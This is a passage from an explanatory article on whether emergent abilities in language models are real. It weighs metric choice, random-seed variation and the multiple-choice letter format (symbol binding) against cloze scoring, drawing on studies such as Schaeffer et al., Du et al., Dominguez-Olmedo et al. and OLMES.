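All the language-model tests keep the models' outputs fixed and change only the scoring, so if a jump disappears, the change in scoring must be the reason. Changing the scoring is a narrower intervention than changing a question's format, which gives the model a different prompt and so produces new outputs.

A continuous metric can recover information lost in scoring only if that information is in the model's outputs. If a model gives the four letters equal probability because it can't bind them to the options, no metric applied to those probabilities will show that it can otherwise identify the correct answer.

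Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and they leave open whether language models can have real ones. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were private, so the researchers could not query them to rescore those families' jumps on tests such as MMLU. They also accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model. Someone who needs correct sums, for example, has good reason to care about accuracy.

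### Does the jump survive a continuous metric?

Wei and colleagues had already found that some jumps persisted under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an output with reference answers. Berti and colleagues count these among the cases that the metric can't explain. However, Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a version of ROUGE and found that both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so a jump under a partial-credit metric doesn't rule out the metric as the cause.

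Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion training tokens. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same pretraining loss, so the researchers plotted performance against loss instead of size.

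On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

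They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same threshold. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have also tested the Brier score, on other models.) The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which might look like gradual learning. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Consider two models that ignore the question altogether, on a test where each letter is correct equally often:

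- **Always A, with full confidence.** It scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5.
- **Equal probability for every letter.** It scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

Suppose the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly across the letters. A model that always puts all its probability on one letter has an accuracy of 25%, and so does a model that gives every letter equal probability and guesses. Moving from the first pattern to the second halves a model's Brier score, from 1.5 to 0.75, although the model has learned only not to favour a letter. Only a score below 0.75 is therefore better than guessing, and the models of Du and colleagues did not get below 0.75 until they reached the loss threshold. The probability of the correct option is easier to interpret, because a model that ignores the question averages 25% on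 it however it divides its probability among the letters.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues infer from the size of the published scores that the earlier researchers divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, giving every option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then be progress towards the score of an even guess, and the jump in ability would remain.

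This is a strong reply for MMLU and C-Eval, but it shows a late start more than a sudden leap, since performance climbs gradually after the threshold. It also doesn't identify what the models acquire at that point. Du and colleagues think the four datasets are simply harder than the others. They note that performance improved from the beginning on RACE, a reading test they prompted in a similar way to MMLU. GSM8K has no answer options, so symbol binding can't explain its threshold, but they did not check GSM8K with a continuous metric.

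### Two groups of training runs

Most graphs of performance against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models of each size, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds per model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalised well to the longer numbers and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A graph based on a single run per size can therefore show a jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on which group each run falls into.

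To check whether exact-match accuracy had created the two groups, researchers replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups still appeared with this measure.

They ran a similar experiment on MMLU, where training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. The smaller model's results changed with the share of MMLU questions:

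- At 5%, most runs had an accuracy close to zero.
- At 10%, one group of runs stayed close to zero and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better.

At 10%, the larger model consistently performed around chance or better. The smaller model's runs also split into two groups when measured by loss on the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single group (p < 0.001). The same runs formed one smooth group when measured by loss on the training text, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the split.

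Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real for individual models, but that the probability of success can change gradually with size. But on MMLU, the two groups differ mainly in whether they can use the format. A model with accuracy near zero isn't producing valid letters, since random letters would score 25%. Many runs in the better group were close to 25%, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not necessarily to choose the right one, much like the smaller Chinchilla models. The models Zhao and colleagues studied were also small and partly reset, and it is unknown how often large models trained from scratch split this way.

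Other results are mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed with web text. Learning changed sharply with model size and with the proportion of biographies, even when the researchers measured it by loss. The survey also covers Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed leaderboard results for thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. However, pooling so many models could blur thresholds that different model families reach at different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

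### Why smooth scores can still be hard to predict

The 2023 paper described performance under continuous metrics as both smooth and predictable. Schaeffer later returned to the second claim with a larger group. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation of a score from start to finish:

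1. Take the log probability that the model gives the correct answer, out of everything it could have produced.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the available options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Turn the shares into a Brier score or an accuracy.

At each step they measured, for every question, how closely the score followed pretraining compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1, but only 40% after step 3. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, while switching to accuracy weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

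Accuracy becomes hard to predict mainly at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Predicting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well. These probabilities tend to rise with compute, as the correct option's does, but they can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct option. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

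This also explains why a model's accuracy can stay at chance while the probability it assigns to the correct answer keeps rising, as Wei and colleagues saw in 2022. On their three multiple-choice tasks, accuracy rose only when the log probabilities of the right and wrong options began to diverge.

Even where the Brier score removes a visible jump, it does not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy can be extrapolated reliably from compute, but only above a threshold that differs from task to task. Below that threshold, forecasts are fragile, although that is where they would be most useful for anticipating a jump.

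## How can the multiple-choice format hide knowledge and create a jump?

A model needs both knowledge and binding to do well on a lettered test, so a sudden gain in binding can look like a sudden gain in knowledge. To illustrate this with a simple formula and invented numbers, let k be a model's accuracy when binding works, and b the share of questions on which it works. On the other questions, the model guesses among four letters.

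accuracy = b·k + (1 − b)/4

| Model | Knowledge (k) | Binding (b) | Score by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 35% | 0 | 25% |
| Second | 42% | 0 | 25% |
| Third | 50% | 0.1 | 27.5% |
| Fourth | 58% | 0.8 | 51.4% |
| Largest | 66% | 1 | 66% |

Knowledge rises by seven or eight points at every step. The score doesn't move at first, then gains 2.5, 24 and 15 points. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the two smallest models have none of this knowledge.

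The formula can also be written as accuracy − 25% = b × (k − 25%). Because binding (b) multiplies everything the model knows beyond chance (k − 25%), better binding can raise scores on easy and hard questions together, which is necessary for a jump in the average.

The formula doesn't explain why b should rise quickly, but Olmo's abrupt improvement on Colors during training shows that b can. The formula also assumes, as a simplification, that binding either works or fails, and that it works equally often on easy and hard questions.

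### Why a new metric can't repair the score

If the two smallest models in the table spread their probability evenly over the letters, no metric can distinguish them, although one has more knowledge than the other. A tester would need to get different outputs by changing the prompt or training the models further.

If a model only weakly binds answers to their letters, the correct letter may still score slightly higher than the others on average, and a continuous metric can detect this difference. The metric and the format can therefore both contribute to a jump.

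If the metric causes the jump, it should disappear when testers keep the lettered answer choices but replace accuracy with the Brier score. If the format causes the jump, it should disappear when they keep accuracy but switch to cloze. Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the scoring, so they could not test the format explanation.

### MMLU in both formats

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, made both changes. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and plotted the scores against pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

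When models had to answer with a letter, accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance up to about 10²² FLOPs and then climbed. The Brier score also improved sharply, so changing the metric did not remove the jump. With cloze prompts, accuracy rose more smoothly and predictably.

The researchers then did the reverse with ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers had usually scored in the cloze format. Neither benchmark showed a jump in that format. When they rewrote the questions with lettered options, a jump appeared between about 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs and persisted under the Brier score.

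This is the most direct evidence that the format can create a jump, because the models and the questions were the same in both conditions. The MMLU result also agrees with Du and colleagues, who found a threshold under continuous metrics in models they trained themselves. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure binding by shuffling the options. They mention that smaller models strongly prefer the letter A, which fits a failure of binding, though other demands of the format could contribute too.

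### Do newer models know more?

Their paper is mainly about training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a test's type of task during training, without using the test's own questions. Some developers put instruction data into pretraining, and others choose their training text by how well it improves test scores. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* describes a deliberate case, in which the developers had a larger model write four multiple-choice questions about each web page in an educational set, then used the questions to improve their own model's weak performance on the lettered format.

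Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K's maths problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For the lettered tests, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests.

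The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions, not necessarily because they know more. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, since the newer models had no advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag until the format changed.

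Two versions of one model show how large the effect can be. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo-7B early in 2024 and OLMo-7B-0424 a few months later, announcing a 24-point improvement on MMLU. The update had instruction data in its pretraining. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) scored both versions in both formats. On MMLU, the letter score rose from 28.3% to 54.4% and the cloze score from 40.5% to 42.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the letter score rose from 20.8%, about chance for five options, to 85.8%, while the cloze score fell from 70.8% to 70.4%.

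The cloze scores probably understate the real improvement, because they rise slowly even when models differ greatly in ability. But the first OLMo-7B very likely had enough common sense to do better than guessing on CommonsenseQA.

### Moving the jump by fine-tuning

If small models have knowledge that they can't express as a letter, a little practice with the format should reveal it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models from before November 2023 at several points during fine-tuning. At each point, they estimated the compute at which scores begin to rise above chance and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that this line explains.

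| Test | Fine-tuning examples | Gains start at (FLOPs) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

After training on 64,000 examples, gains on MMLU start at about one twenty-third of the original compute. This is equivalent to moving the starting point from the 6.9-billion-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter model in the Pythia family of open models. A steady rise largely replaces the jump, even though the metric is still accuracy.

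However, a shift after fine-tuning is not enough to show that the models lacked binding, because fine-tuning may teach other things too. The examples are real test questions with answers, so models could also learn facts from them, or learn what kind of answer such questions usually have. Binding alone also cannot explain the shift on GSM8K, which has no lettered options. Its starting point still moved by a factor of five after 64,000 examples and about seventeen after 320,000, so practice with worked solutions must have helped in some other way.

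Two other results make binding a more plausible explanation for MMLU. First, the 64,000 examples contain roughly 20 million tokens, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 300 billion on which the Pythia models were trained. That is very little text for learning 57 subjects, but it could be enough for learning a format. Second, cloze scores show knowledge at less compute than the original starting point. Pythia-1B used about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and Gu and colleagues report that it scored 31.1% on MMLU in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. On ARC-Easy, it scored 63.4% and 24.0%.

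On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, fine-tuning reduced the gap between newer and older models only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected this was because most of their fine-tuning questions had four options, so the models had practised A to D but not the later letters. When they cut each MMLU-Pro question to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Some of what the models learned may therefore be specific to the letters they practised with.

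### When letters overtake cloze

Neither format is better for all models. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores during training. Early on, only its cloze score was above chance. After about 400 billion training tokens, the letter score began to rise and ended well above the cloze score, which levelled off.

Their results for finished base models, with five worked examples in the prompt, follow the same pattern.

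| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 | 24.9 | 72.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 | 25.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 | 70.6 | 84.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 92.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 | 97.7 | 89.6 |

The two Pythia models and Falcon all score equally poorly when they answer with letters, although Falcon answers four out of five ARC-Easy questions correctly in the cloze format. For the strongest models, the cloze format hides ability instead. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-70B gets 6% of questions wrong with letters and 31% wrong with cloze.

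*Small vs. Large Language Models*, by Silveira, Lima and colleagues, reports a similar reversal on Portuguese university entrance exams. They showed a model one option at a time and asked it to state the probability that the option was right, instead of using cloze scoring. This raised the accuracy of Tucano-2B from 23.8% to 33.3% but lowered that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 69.9% to 40.4%.

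The OLMES standard requires testers to run both formats and report the better score. This is sensible for comparing finished models, but the scores being compared can come from different formats. The official MMLU scores of the two OLMo versions are 40.5% from cloze and 54.4% from letters, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure improvement in either format. A graph of the better score against model size could also bend where the format changes.

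In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, which describes the next generation of those models, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to the purpose of each test. They used cloze to compare two ways of splitting text into tokens, because they considered it more informative for small models, and the models in that experiment had one billion parameters and had seen only 100 billion tokens. For the finished models, they generally ran both formats and kept the better score. The exceptions were MMLU and the multiple-choice tests they had held back during development, where they used only letters because all the relevant models did much better that way.

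### The better format also depends on the task

In the cloze format, a model can't sensibly judge an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options. Questions that begin "Which of the following" have a similar problem. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies without worked examples.

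| Test | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Models score higher with letters on the question-answering tests and higher with cloze on the three tests that require a continuation or a missing word. Lee and colleagues attribute the cloze advantage to pretraining, in which models learn to continue text. They also point out that poor binding can't explain this advantage in models that bind well on other tests. For example, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral base model scored 92.8% on ARC-Challenge with letters but 25.2% on HellaSwag, which is chance level.

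With two worked examples, the same model scored 81.4% on HellaSwag, almost equal to its cloze score of 81.7%. Without examples, the task may have been unclear, because the prompt gave the start of a passage, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", but no instruction to choose. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.3% without examples, higher than its own cloze score. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the prompt included five examples and an instruction to choose the best continuation, and Llama3-70B did about equally well in both formats. Much of the apparent advantage of cloze on this task therefore comes from an unclear lettered prompt.

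The problem also occurs in Finnish. The test suite *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) reports that answering by letter raised Gemma 3 27B's score on ARC-Challenge from 0.57 to 0.70. On GoldenSwag, a test derived from HellaSwag, all the large models fell to near chance when they answered by letter without worked examples.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose a format for each question. When they trained it on human judgements of which format was suitable, accuracy fell on most tests compared with the better single format, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA. When they trained it on each model's own results, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA.

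These gains may not reflect hidden ability. The paper lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the correct answer, the classifier could exploit a model's failure to bind letters to answers. Suppose a model always answers A on PIQA, which has two options. The classifier could use letters whenever the correct answer is A, and cloze otherwise. Llama 3.2 1B scores 76.7% on PIQA with cloze, so this would give it 50% + half of 76.7%, or 88.3%, and its reported score is 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72.0%, and the reported score is 71.8%.

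### Is it fair to test binding?

Higher scores are one argument for using letters. Another is that binding is useful in itself, since people often refer to things by a label, as in "use option B" or "see clause (c)". A model that can't follow such references has a real limitation, and it's fair to test for it. But when a score mixes this skill with knowledge of chemistry or law, readers can't tell from the score which of the two is missing.

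Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend cloze when the aim is to use small models' results to predict how knowledge will grow. They also propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Equal practice suits base models because developers usually train them further before anyone uses them. It can also change which model family looks best. Without fine-tuning, every Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU, so larger models appear no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, Pythia improves with compute in much the same way as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. However, testers need enough suitable training data, and the resulting curve describes models specialised in the task, which may not be the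 models people want to know about.
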